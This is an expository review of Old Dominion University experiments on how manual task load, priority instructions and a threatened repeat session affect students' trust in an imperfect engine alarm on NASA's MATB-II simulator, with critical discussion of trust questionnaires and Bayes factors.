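# How task load and priority instructions affect operators' trust in imperfect automation

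## The simulator, the manual task and the imperfect alarm

Trust in automation, a topic in human factors research (the study of how people work with machines), concerns the attitude of someone who relies on an automated system without being certain that it will help them well. Much of the research deals with people who do several tasks at once. For example, a pilot in rough air may steer by hand while an automated alarm monitors the temperature and pressure of the engines. When its red light comes on, sometimes an engine is failing, but sometimes nothing is wrong and the pilot has looked away from the steering for no reason. Over time, the pilot forms an opinion of how reliable the alarm is.

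Making the steering harder, or telling the operator which task to put first, does not change how often the alarm is right. If the operator's trust in the alarm changes anyway, the cause has to lie in the operator's situation: how much of the alarm's behaviour the operator sees, how much effort is left for judging it, or how the whole session feels. Most of the direct evidence comes from one research group at Old Dominion University in Virginia, which tests students on a simple flight simulator.

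### Four tasks on one screen

The simulator is NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery. *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research* (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992) introduced it as a benchmark set of tasks that resemble an aircrew's work but do not require pilots as test subjects. The trust experiments use MATB-II, a later version from NASA's Langley Research Center, documented in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software for Human Performance* (Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues, 2011). Researchers still use the battery, and *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) reports on 72 students who worked on OpenMATB, an open-source descendant. In each version, the operator sits at an ordinary monitor rather than in a replica cockpit, uses a joystick and a mouse or keyboard, and sees the tasks together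 on one screen.

The tracking task occupies the top centre. A round target drifts across a grid, and the operator uses a joystick to bring it back to the middle. The target represents the aircraft's heading, and a dotted square at the centre represents its intended route. The target never stops drifting, so the operator has to attend to it more or less continuously. The software samples the target's position 20 times a second and computes the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the centre. A higher figure means worse steering, and one large deviation raises it more than several small ones.

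The monitoring task is to the left of the tracking task. It has four vertical gauges, each with a pointer that wobbles around the middle of its scale. A fault sends one pointer to the top or bottom. There are two lights above the gauges, a green one that is normally on and a red one that is normally off. In the standard battery, the lights are independent of the gauges. When the operator notices that a light or gauge has left its normal state, they reset it.

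The trust experiments use the lights differently. In *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) used them to signal the state of the gauges, which represent the temperature and pressure of two engines. Green means "normal" and red means "warning". Participants later rate their trust in this automation.

In the resource management task, at the bottom of the screen, the operator keeps two fuel tanks near a target level of 2,500 units by switching eight pumps on and off. Sato and colleagues set tank A to lose 1,000 units a minute and tank B to lose 500, while each pump moves 900. One pump therefore supplies slightly too little for tank A and far too much for tank B, so the operator has to keep adjusting the pumps. Eight times in a block, a pump also fails for ten seconds. The task still needs less attention than tracking, because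 the tank levels change slowly and an occasional glance is enough.

In the communication task, the operator listens to recorded messages that each tell an aircraft to retune one of its radios. The operator obeys messages with their own call sign, "NASA 504", and ignores the rest.

Researchers switch tasks on and off to suit their question, which matters when comparing results. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, gave participants only the tracking and monitoring tasks. The 2022 experiment added the fuel-tank task. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, reanalysed a third data set that had a radio-message task instead of the fuel-tank task.

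Novstrup, Tynan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing a Piloting Task Simulator with Real-time Performance Feedback*, found that participants using the US Air Force's version of the battery often had little idea how well they were doing. A gauge could go into a fault state, reach its time limit and return to normal without anyone noticing, and nothing bad followed. Someone who looked at the gauge after it had reset might mistake a true warning for a false one. This was probably rare in the 2022 experiment, where participants took about three seconds on average to respond to a true warning. The lack of consequences is a more serious problem, because a pilot's trust in an alarm presumably depends partly on what happens when the alarm is wrong, and nothing happens to a student who misses an engine fault.

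### Task load and workload

Task load is the demand that the experimenter sets. In these experiments it depends only on the frequency of the force that pushes the tracking target off centre. At low task load the frequency is 0.06 Hz, or one cycle about every 17 seconds. At high task load it is 0.12 Hz, or one cycle about every 8 seconds, so the operator has to correct the target roughly twice as often. The gauges, the alarm and the fuel tanks stay the same.

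Workload is the burden that meeting that demand places on the operator. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland (1988) describe it as arising from the interaction between the requirements of a task, the circumstances, and the operator's skills, behaviour and perceptions. Two people can therefore report quite different workloads for the same task. Hart and Staveland also note that operators who consider their workload excessive may behave as though overloaded, for instance by dropping tasks, even when the objective demands are low.

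The NASA-TLX questionnaire has become the usual way to measure workload. Respondents rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. NASA describes the standard score as a weighted average of these six ratings, but the Old Dominion experiments use the unweighted sum. Each rating runs from 1 to 21, so totals fall between 6 and 126.

A change in task load does not always change workload. In the 2022 experiment, doubling the tracking frequency raised the average workload score from 66 to 77. In the 2019 experiment, the same doubling, from 0.06 to 0.12 Hz, barely changed the score (49.8 and 51.7), which the researchers had not expected. One plausible reason is that participants in 2019 had capacity to spare, since they had no fuel tanks to manage and half as many alarms to answer. However, the two experiments used different participants, and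 nobody has tested that explanation directly. In the trust results, "a harder manual task" therefore describes only what the experimenter changed, and researchers have to check in each experiment whether the operators also felt more heavily loaded.

### What "70% reliable" means

An alarm of this kind compares a noisy reading with a threshold, and the threshold determines which mistakes it makes. A system that needs little evidence before it warns will produce false alarms (warnings without a fault), while one that needs a lot will produce misses (faults without a warning). Sato (2020) describes this trade-off in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, a master's thesis on the experiment published in 2022.

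The alarm in the experiments sometimes gives false alarms but never misses a fault. Each participant works through two 20-minute blocks, one at low and one at high task load, in an order that varies between participants. In each block of the 2022 experiment, the red box lights up 40 times at random moments. In 28 of these cases, a pointer has gone to the end of its gauge, and the participant clicks the red box, the green box and the gauge at fault. In the other 12, all four pointers are where they should be, and the participant resets the boxes and leaves the gauges alone. The red box looks the same in both cases and does not show which gauge is at fault, so the participant has to look away from the tracking target and check the gauges after every warning.

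The 70% figure is the chance that a given warning is true (28 out of 40). It doesn't measure how many faults the alarm catches, which is all of them. An imaginary alarm with the same headline figure could do the opposite, missing some faults but never giving a false warning.

| In one block | Alarm in the 2022 experiment | Imaginary alarm that only misses |
|---|---|---|
| Faults with a warning | 28 | 28 |
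| Warnings without a fault | 12 | 0 |
| Faults without a warning | 0 | 12 |
| Events on which the alarm is right | 28 of 40 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Chance that a warning is true | 70% | 100% |
| Share of faults that bring a warning | 100% | 70% |

With the imaginary alarm, a sensible operator would act on every warning at once and keep checking the gauges in between. The real alarm is always right when the box is green, so it makes sense to check the gauges only when the box turns red. The 70% figure leaves out the long periods when the box is correctly green, so the alarm gives correct information for far more than 70% of the session.

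Participants have to discover this for themselves. In 2019 the researchers told them that the system was imperfect but did not give the figure. A participant who distrusts the green box and keeps glancing at the gauges is therefore not irrational, though in this set-up the glances never reveal a fault that the alarm missed.

Sato and colleagues left out misses because Karpinsky and colleagues (2018), in the experiment theirs builds on, had found no difference between misses and false alarms in performance or trust. This simplified the design, but the results cover only trust in an alarm that sounds when nothing is wrong, not trust in one that misses an engine failure. The alarm's reliability was near the level below which some researchers consider an imperfect aid worse than none.

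### Dwell time

The researchers record eye movements to find out how much of the alarm's behaviour the operator takes in. They draw a boundary around each task's display and calculate dwell time, the share of the session the operator spends looking inside that boundary. In the 2022 experiment, the average dwell time on the monitoring display, which holds both the gauges and the alarm, was 13% at low task load and 11% at high task load, or about 156 and 132 seconds over 20 minutes.

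Dwell time is an imperfect measure of attention. People can attend to something they are not looking at directly, and they may well notice a box turning from green to red at the edge of their vision. Sato acknowledges that people don't always attend to what they are looking at, but argues that they mostly do when they have to monitor several changing displays. Dwell time also ignores the order of looks. An operator who stares at the gauges once for two minutes has the same dwell time as one who glances at them 120 times for a second each, although the second operator will have seen many more of the alarm's decisions. Cui and colleagues therefore calculated how predictably the eyes move from one display to the next, and Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, have since related that measure to trust.

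### Reading a Bayes factor

The Old Dominion experiments use Bayes factors to measure the strength of their evidence. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observed data are under a model that includes an effect (say, that high task load changes trust) than under one that leaves it out.

A Bayes factor of about 3 means that the data are three times more probable if the effect exists than if it doesn't. These researchers follow a convention in which evidence counts as "substantial" from a factor of 3, though that word overstates its strength. With a factor of 3, someone who initially gave the effect a 50% chance should raise that to 75%. A factor of about 16 counts as "strong" and would raise the same person's estimate from 50% to 94%. With a factor of 1/4, the data are four times more probable without the effect, and the estimate would fall from 50% to 20%.

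That last value shows why the researchers prefer Bayes factors to the more familiar significance test, in which failing to find an effect does not count as evidence that there is none. Bayes factors can distinguish evidence of no effect from inconclusive data. A result of 1/4 is modest evidence of no effect. If the result is between 1/3 and 3, the data hardly favour either model, and with 34 to 38 participants in the analysis, quite a few results fall in that range.

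A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not the size of the effect. The Bayes factor of about 15 is strong evidence that dwell time on the monitoring display fell, but it fell by only two percentage points.

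## Performance-based trust and the questionnaires that measure it

In the 2022 experiment, participants filled in two trust questionnaires after each 20-minute block, and the researchers compared the scores from the low-load and high-load blocks. The two questionnaires have different origins and can indicate different levels of trust in the same alarm.

The researchers take their definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that applies research on trust between people to trust in machines. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. A pilot using the engine alarm is uncertain whether a given warning is true, and vulnerable because ignoring a true one could mean losing an engine.

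Because the definition refers to the individual's goals, trust depends on the situation as well as the machine. An alarm that is right 70% of the time may be helpful to a pilot with nothing else to do but a nuisance to one who is struggling to stay on course.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that people can base trust on. Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, and includes its reliability and predictability. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

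Suppose the engine alarm goes off and the pilot finds nothing wrong. A pilot who judges the alarm only by its performance will count this as a mistake and trust it a little less. A pilot who understands the process may know that the alarm has a low threshold so that it catches every overheating engine. That pilot will expect an occasional false alarm and need not trust the alarm less. If the pilot learned that the manufacturer had designed the alarm for a different engine, this information about its purpose would be a reason to trust it less, even if it had never been wrong.

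People also infer one kind of information from another. After many correct warnings, a pilot may conclude that the alarm's method is sound and that its designers were competent. According to Lee and See, trust can be quite stable when it rests on several bases and volatile when it rests on only one.

The students in the simulator have not used the alarm before, so they have little besides its performance on which to base their trust. Performance-based trust would therefore probably change first if a harder manual task left them less time to watch how the alarm performs.

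Chancey's doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), provides some support for this. In a statistical analysis of how false alarms affected people's use of an alarm, Chancey found that the effect ran through the three bases of trust in sequence, starting with performance. The ratings were correlated in a way that fits this sequence, but the analysis does not show that one basis changed before another.

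### Trust, compliance and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. According to Lee and See, beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other researchers have defined trust as the intention (a willingness to be vulnerable) or as the act of depending on someone.

Lee and See object that treating behaviour as trust confuses trust with everything else that affects behaviour, such as workload and operators' confidence in their own skill. An operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. This distinction is especially important in experiments on task load. A busy participant may take longer to answer a warning because the joystick needs constant attention, and a researcher who treated the delay as a measure of trust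 would wrongly conclude that trust had fallen.

Lee and See use "reliance" for any use of automation, but researchers who study alarms often use it more narrowly and pair it with "compliance". Yamani's *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* illustrates the difference with a smoke detector. Leaving the building when the detector sounds is compliance, and staying inside while it is silent is reliance. In the simulator, participants comply with the alarm by checking the gauges when the box turns red, and rely on it by leaving the gauges alone while the box is green. However, the instructions in the 2022 experiment required participants to respond to every red light, so their responses may reflect obedience to the experimenter as much as trust in the alarm.

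Compliance and reliance can change separately. Chancey, Handley and colleagues (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, gave 88 participants a flight task and an alarm that was 90% reliable at some times and 60% reliable at others. The alarm tended to give false alarms for one group and miss problems for another. The rate of false alarms affected compliance but not reliance, and the rate of misses affected reliance but not compliance.

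Trust ratings helped to explain the link between false alarms and compliance, but not the link between misses and reliance. The researchers therefore rejected the idea that people have one kind of trust in an alarm's warnings and another in its silence. The result also means that measuring trust with a questionnaire is not a substitute for observing what operators do.

### The Chancey questionnaire

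In the same study, participants rated their trust on each of Lee and See's three bases, with a questionnaire that the Old Dominion group has used ever since. It adapts an older questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor on trust between people and computers. Participants rate 13 statements about "the automated aid" from 1 ("not descriptive") to 12 ("very descriptive"). Sato and colleagues analysed the three groups of statements separately.

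| Subscale | Statements | Possible scores | What participants rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 5 | 5 to 60 | Whether the aid's advice helps them reliably and consistently |
| Process | 5 | 5 to 60 | Whether they understand how the aid behaves and know how to use it |
| Purpose | 3 | 3 to 36 | Whether they believe the aid even when its advice is unusual or they cannot tell if it is correct |

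The names of the subscales are a little misleading. Madsen and Gregor called the purpose statements "faith", which describes them better because none of them is about why the alarm was built. The process statements are partly about knowing how to use the aid, and a participant can agree with one of them without knowing exactly how the aid works. The performance statements match their label most closely.

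A fall of 5 points on the performance subscale is equal to one step on each of its five statements. For example, a participant whose score drops from 45 to 40 has gone from an average rating of 9 out of 12 to 8. That is 9% of the subscale's 55-point range. This is a modest loss of trust, and the participant still thinks quite well of the alarm.

A group's average score can hide differences between participants. The mean falls by 5 points if everyone drops by 5, but also if half the participants drop by 10 and the rest don't change. The scores also aren't estimates of reliability. A participant who scores 42, which is 70% of the maximum, doesn't necessarily think the alarm is right 70% of the time. Calibration, or how well trust matches what an alarm can do, needs a different kind of measurement.

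All 13 statements contain the words "perform well", as in "The automated aid's advice reliably helps me perform well." This wording follows from Lee and See's definition, in which trust is about the person's goals. But when the experimenter makes the manual task harder, the target drifts further off centre, and participants can see that they are doing worse. Someone who has just steered badly for 20 minutes may be reluctant to agree that anything helped them perform well, even if the alarm was right as often as before.

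A lower score could therefore have at least three causes. Participants may have seen less of the alarm's behaviour and underestimated its reliability. They may have judged its reliability correctly but found it less useful, because looking away from a fast-moving target harms their performance more. Or they may have lowered their rating because they were disappointed with their own steering. Only the first is a mistake about the alarm. The questionnaire cannot distinguish these causes because it has no question about how many of the warnings were true.

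### The Jian checklist

The second questionnaire is older, and researchers in many fields use it. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, objected that earlier questionnaires reflected their designers' own theories of trust. They wanted to start from what people understand by "trust", and carried out three studies of this.

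In the first study, seven graduate students of linguistics or English described trust and distrust in writing and sorted a list of words taken from dictionaries, thesauri and earlier questionnaires. This left 96 words. In the second study, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some rated the words for trust in general, some for trust between people and some for trust in automated systems. The researchers kept the 30 words with the strongest positive or negative links to trust. In the third study, 30 people rated how similar the words were in all 435 possible pairs.

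Jian and colleagues used the similarity ratings to sort the words into 12 clusters and wrote one statement for each. "Cruel" and "harm" became a statement that the system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome. "Honesty", "promise", "reliability", "trustworthy", "friendship" and "love" became "The system is reliable." Participants rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust and seven express trust. Researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then add all 12 ratings for a total between 12 and 84.

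The participants in these studies judged words and did not use an automated system. Jian and colleagues said that researchers still had to validate the checklist in experiments with real changes in automation. In the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, expert reviewers note that the final checklist consists of statements, although the participants had rated only words (*Trust in Automation*, 2025). It is unclear whether anyone tested the statements before the checklist came into use.

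The single total also depends on the doubtful assumption that trust and distrust are opposites. Jian and colleagues concluded this from their second study, in which the more strongly people linked a word to trust, the less they linked it to distrust (the correlations were about −0.95). But even if the words are opposites in meaning, people's answers about a particular machine may not be. An operator might reasonably be confident in an alarm that never misses a fault but wary of its warnings because 30% of them are false.

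Later data support this objection. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) analysed 503 completed checklists from six US Army studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment. The answers fell into two related groups, one for trust and one for distrust, as Spain and colleagues had found in 2008 with 60 students.

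Ratings of "dependable" and "reliable" correlated at 0.90, so people who rated a system high on one nearly always rated it high on the other. "Confident" and "wary" correlated at only 0.27, with "wary" reverse-scored. This rose to 0.47 when Wright and colleagues counted each participant once, still much lower than one would expect of opposites. The statement "I am familiar with the system" fitted poorly with the other items. In an experiment with two blocks, familiarity will probably increase from the first to the second whatever happens to trust.

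### Why one score can change without the other

In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) tested whether the two questionnaires measure the same thing. They combined the ratings of 129 students from four Old Dominion experiments that used the same alarm. A confirmatory factor analysis checks whether people's answers follow a proposed grouping of the questionnaire statements. The multilevel version was necessary because each student filled in the questionnaires more than once. It separates stable differences between people, such as a tendency to give any machine high ratings, from changes in one person's ratings between blocks.

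As expected, answers to the Chancey questionnaire fell into performance, process and purpose, and answers to the Jian questionnaire fell into trust and distrust. However, the two questionnaires were only weakly related. The Jian trust statements predicted all three Chancey subscales to a small or moderate degree, while the distrust statements predicted none.

This is good evidence that researchers should not treat the two scores as interchangeable, but it doesn't establish which measures trust better. The sample is modest for such a complicated model, and the data all come from one laboratory and one simple alarm. Yamani and Chancey also helped to develop one of the two questionnaires. Some of the separation may come from the wording. All the Jian distrust statements are unfavourable to the machine, whereas the Chancey questionnaire has no unfavourable statements and repeats "perform well"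 in every line. People may answer similarly worded statements in similar ways, whatever they think of the alarm.

The simplest reason task load might affect one score and not the other is the content of the statements. A harder tracking task could easily change whether the alarm seems to help participants perform well, but it gives them no reason to think the alarm has become deceptive or underhanded.

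Adding up the ratings widens the difference between the two questionnaires. Suppose high task load lowers each Chancey performance rating by one step. The total would fall by 5 points on a 55-point range, or 9%. The same shift on a seven-point scale is about half a step. If it affected only the Jian ratings for "dependable" and "reliable", the total would fall by about 1 point on a 72-point range, or less than 2%. Even if it affected all the trust statements except familiarity, the total would fall by less than 5%. With 34 participants, a change of that size is easy to miss. In the 2022 experiment, where only the Chancey scores fell, the Bayes factors for the Jian total were all inconclusive.

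Low sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, because the Jian score has also changed when the Chancey score did not. Yamani and colleagues combined four experiments. With higher task load, both scores fell in one experiment, and only the Chancey score fell in two. In the fourth, participants who had the fuel-tank task as well as the tracking and monitoring tasks gave the alarm higher Jian ratings than those without it, but similar Chancey ratings.

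The scores agreed in a later experiment with a different task, in which the automation's reliability varied. Yamani reports that participants gave lower ratings on the Jian checklist and on all three Chancey subscales when the automation was 70% reliable than when it was perfect. Scores on the two questionnaires may agree when the automation gets worse but differ when only the operator's situation changes. But a drop from 100% to 70% is large, and even an insensitive questionnaire would probably detect it.

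## Task load: what a harder manual task does to trust

In three studies from Old Dominion University, participants trusted the alarm less when the tracking task was harder, although the alarm was right just as often. A fourth study found no overall effect, but whether trust rose or fell seemed to depend on what participants thought they had to lose.

### The original finding

Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments in which participants did a tracking task with a joystick while a 70% reliable alarm monitored the gauges. Participants had no fuel tanks or radio messages to manage. The researchers varied the difficulty of the tracking task, kept the alarm's reliability the same, and recorded where participants looked.

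Under high task load, participants gave the alarm lower scores for performance and process, but not for purpose. They also spent less time looking at the monitoring display. The purpose result fits the idea that a busy operator's general faith in an alarm is more stable than their opinion of its performance. However, the purpose subscale is shorter than the other two, so it is probably less precise and could have missed a small change.

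Karpinsky and colleagues also tested whether the loss of trust could explain why participants looked at the monitoring display less. They used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that doesn't. In a hypothetical case, high task load lowers trust by 5 points and dwell time on the monitoring display by 3 percentage points. If, at a given task load, each point of trust lost goes with a fall of 0.2 percentage points in dwell time, then 5 × 0.2, or 1 percentage point, of the effect runs through trust. The remaining 2 percentage points are the part that does not run through trust.

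Trust mediated the link between task load and attention in the first experiment but not in the second, which is weak support for mediation. Even two positive results would not have shown whether trust or attention changed first. The researchers controlled task load but not trust, so the link between trust and attention is only a correlation. Participants may have looked less because they trusted the alarm less, or they may have trusted it less because they had seen less of it.

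In their paper on the 2019 experiment, Sato and colleagues give two different explanations of Karpinsky's result. In the abstract, they say that task load reduces trust, which then reduces attention. In the introduction, they say that the tracking task draws attention away from the alarm, so participants misperceive its behaviour and trust it less. If trust falls first, something other than reduced attention to the alarm must cause it to fall.

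In Karpinsky's experiments, lower trust also went with less looking at the gauges. Researchers usually interpret eye movements the other way, taking frequent looks at an automated system as a sign of distrust because people check what they do not trust, as Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) explain in their review, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. The likely reason for the difference is that operators also have to watch the tracking task. An operator who distrusts the alarm may want to check the gauges more often but be unable to do so without losing control of the target. In this simulator, a short dwell time is therefore not good evidence that someone trusts the alarm.

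### A threat to repeat the session

Sato and colleagues thought that the lack of consequences in the simulator might explain Karpinsky's result, because participants with a difficult tracking task might neglect the alarm if nothing depended on it. In the 2019 experiment, they therefore told half the participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, though they never carried out this threat. They expected high task load to lower trust in both groups, but less in the threatened group.

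The researchers recruited 40 people and analysed data from 38, 19 in each group, because the eye tracker failed for the other two. Participants seem to have believed the threat, because after a practice session they rated the risk at an average of 44 with the threat and 30 without it, on a scale from 5 to 60 (Bayes factor about 153). They then filled in the Chancey questionnaire halfway through each of the two blocks.

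Without the threat, the average performance-based trust score fell from 46.31 at low task load to 42.84 at high task load. With the threat, it rose from 45.21 to 48.47. Each change is about 6% of the subscale's range, or two-thirds of a step on each of its five statements.

The two changes almost cancel out. Across all 38 participants the average fell by only 0.1 points, and the Bayes factor of 1/4.11 is modest evidence that task load had no overall effect. But the experiment does support an interaction, meaning that task load affected the two groups differently. Its Bayes factor was 4.60, which would raise a 50% belief in the interaction to 82%.

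The evidence for each change on its own is much weaker. The Bayes factor for the fall in trust without the threat was 0.75, so the data were slightly more probable if trust had not changed. The Bayes factor for the rise with the threat was 1.88, which would raise a 50% belief that trust had changed to 65%. Sato sets out the convention the group follows, in which a factor between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention".

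The evidence for an interaction can be stronger than the evidence for either of the changes behind it, because the interaction is the difference between them. Here the difference is 6.7 points, about twice the size of either change. The published test results imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 11.9 points. The threat therefore probably altered the effect of task load on trust, but 38 people are too few to show whether it prevented a fall, caused a rise or did some of both.

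Changes in score also varied a good deal between participants. The same test results imply a standard deviation of about 9 points without the threat and 6 with it. If the changes followed a bell curve, roughly a third of each group had scores that moved in the opposite direction to the group's average change.

Chance differences in the alarm's behaviour may explain some of this variation. Each block had 20 warnings, 6 of them false, and participants rated their trust at the halfway point. If the warnings came at an even rate, a participant had seen about 10 by then, including about 3 false ones. Because the order was random, the same person could easily have seen 2 false alarms in the first half of one block and 4 in the first half of the other. The alarm would then have looked 80% reliable in one block and 60% in the other.

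Process-based trust followed a similar pattern, but the evidence for an interaction was weaker (Bayes factor 2.31). Purpose-based trust showed no clear effects. Of the nine tests on the trust scores, only the interaction for performance-based trust had a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of an effect.

These results do not justify the paper's title, *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*. Reported workload hardly differed between the blocks (Bayes factor 1/3.31), so "high-workload" is misleading. The word "increases" is also too strong for a change with a Bayes factor of 1.88.

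The title could instead refer to the difference between the groups at high task load, which is how Sato and colleagues describe the finding in their abstract. At high load, participants with the threat scored 5.6 points higher than those without it. However, the researchers did not report a test of that difference, and their test of the overall difference between the groups was inconclusive (Bayes factor 1/1.73).

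Participants' behaviour changed less than their ratings. The researchers found no clear effect of task load or the threat on dwell time. At high task load, participants were somewhat more likely to look from the monitoring display straight back to the tracking display (a probability of 0.46, versus 0.41 at low task load), so the harder tracking task had some effect on attention. They responded to true warnings about equally fast at both levels. They made errors on 26% of these warnings at high task load and 19% at low, but the evidence for a difference was inconclusive.

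Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they generally did not replicate Karpinsky's results. They suggest that the threat made participants more variable, which would make an effect of task load harder to detect. They also suggest that the harder tracking task may have required more joystick movement but not much more attention. However, the same change in tracking frequency raised reported workload in 2022.

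The introduction to the paper on the 2022 experiment reverses the earlier result. Sato and colleagues write there that high task load lowers performance-based trust only when operators perceive a high risk, but average trust fell in the group without the threat and rose in the group with it. They also cite the 2019 experiment as evidence that people trust the alarm less and look at it less under high task load, although it found no overall effect on either. A reader of only this introduction would think that the 2019 experiment had confirmed Karpinsky's findings.

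Risk also probably does not raise trust in general. In the experiment in *How Can I Trust You?*, 40 people used driving automation in a high-risk and a low-risk situation. Their average trust rating was much lower in the high-risk drive (3.77) than in the low-risk drive (5.72).

The two experiments involved different kinds of risk. On a dangerous road, an automation failure could presumably contribute to an accident, which gives the driver a reason to be wary of the automation. In the 2019 experiment, the risk was a longer session, which participants could avoid by performing well. This may have made them appreciate any help, even from an unreliable alarm. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

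Sato and colleagues suggest that training programmes could use risk to raise people's trust in automation. One statistical interaction, found in 38 people, is weak evidence for that advice. Raising trust in an alarm is also not necessarily an improvement when 30% of its warnings are false.

### Interruptions

If harder tracking lowers trust by drawing attention away from the alarm, other distractions might do the same. Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024), in *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking*, tested this by interrupting participants with radio messages.

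The analysis covered 39 of the 40 students recruited, leaving out one who made errors on more than half of the monitoring events. Each student completed one 20-minute block with easy tracking and one with difficult tracking. Some students received 4 radio messages per block and the others received 16. Each message took about 30 seconds, so messages occupied about 2 minutes of each block for the first group and 8 minutes for the second.

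Participants trusted the alarm less when tracking was difficult, as in Karpinsky's experiments. The number of messages did not affect their trust, but participants responded faster to the messages when these were infrequent and tracking was easy.

Cui and colleagues reanalysed the eye movements from this experiment to see how widely participants spread their attention. They used a measure called stationary gaze entropy:

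*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability that the participant is looking at display *i*. The entropy is 0 for someone who looks at only one display, and about 1.58 for someone who divides their time equally among three. The average was 0.72 with easy tracking and 0.58 with difficult tracking. For comparison, a participant who looked at the tracking display 86% of the time, and divided the rest equally between the other two, would have an entropy of about 0.72. At 90%, the entropy would be about 0.57.

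Harder tracking made participants concentrate their looks on one display (Bayes factor about 28 million), while more frequent messages made them spread their looks more widely (Bayes factor 17.5). Both changes gave participants more to do, but only harder tracking lowered their trust. This fits the theory that people trust the alarm less because they see less of it, not simply because they are busier.

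Yamani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from one of Sato's experiments. Higher performance-based trust went with less predictable eye movements, while process-based and purpose-based trust had no such link. This result is also a correlation, so it does not show whether looking around more widely raises trust.

The evidence that interruptions do not affect trust is weaker than the evidence about tracking. Each participant experienced both levels of tracking difficulty, so the researchers could compare people with themselves. For interruptions, they compared two groups of about 20 people, who may have differed in how generously they rate any machine. With groups this size, an effect must be about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, for a conventional test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The overall effect of task load on performance-based trust in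 2022 was about 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of interruptions as large as that of task load.

### The size of the effect and evidence from other groups

The results of the Old Dominion experiments are as follows. The sizes are changes in the score for performance-based trust.

| Experiment | Trust at high task load | Size and strength of the evidence |
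|---|---|---|
| Karpinsky and colleagues, 2018 | Lower | Performance and process scores fell, but purpose scores did not |
| 2019, without the threat (19 people) | Lower | 3.5 points, Bayes factor 0.75 |
| 2019, with the threat (19 people) | Higher | 3.3 points, Bayes factor 1.88 |
| 2019, both groups together (38 people) | No overall change | 0.1 points, Bayes factor 1/4.11 |
| 2022, both groups together (34 people) | Lower | 2.6 points, Bayes factor 3.24 |
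| Sato and colleagues, 2024 (39 people) | Lower | Trust fell with harder tracking but did not vary with the number of messages |

The effect is small. In 2022, participants' average rating of the alarm on each performance statement fell from 8.8 to 8.3 out of 12 under high task load, still well above the middle of the scale. These averages combine two groups given different instructions about which task to put first, and the effect of task load depended on the instructions.

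Yamani co-authored all four studies, and the experiments used the same simulator with mostly young participants who had never seen the alarm before. Agreement between three of the studies makes it less likely that the effect is a fluke, but it doesn't show that experienced operators, or people using a different alarm, would respond the same way.

Experience with an alarm may well affect how much operators trust it. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 participants complete three sessions with a 70% reliable alarm, and also varied the difficulty of the tracking task. Performance-based trust increased over the sessions even as participants looked at the monitoring task less and less, whereas trust fell when Karpinsky and colleagues made tracking harder. Participants in the other experiments had only a short practice and two 20-minute blocks, so those results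 describe first impressions of the alarm. They can't show whether an operator who has used an alarm for months would still trust it less when task load is high.

No other laboratory appears to have repeated the basic experiment, which combined a manual task of varying difficulty, an alarm of fixed reliability and a trust questionnaire. The closest recent study, from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, is *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). It tested 17 military aviators on the researchers' own version of the task battery. The automation could take over any of the four tasks, with a reliability of 70% or 90%.

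Each five-minute trial included easier and harder periods, and Ranes and colleagues varied the order. The aviators rated their trust once, at the end of the trial, so each rating covered both kinds of period. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected how much the aviators used the automation. They did not test whether a higher task load lowered stated trust, so their study neither supports nor contradicts the Old Dominion results.

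Research on people who work with AI has linked trust to workload but has not established which causes the other. *Performance Trust in AI Reduces Cognitive Workload* found that participants who trusted an AI system's performance more reported a lower workload (standardised coefficient −0.385). The title presents trust as the cause, but the same correlation could arise if a high workload made people trust the system less, or if a more helpful system both increased trust and reduced workload.

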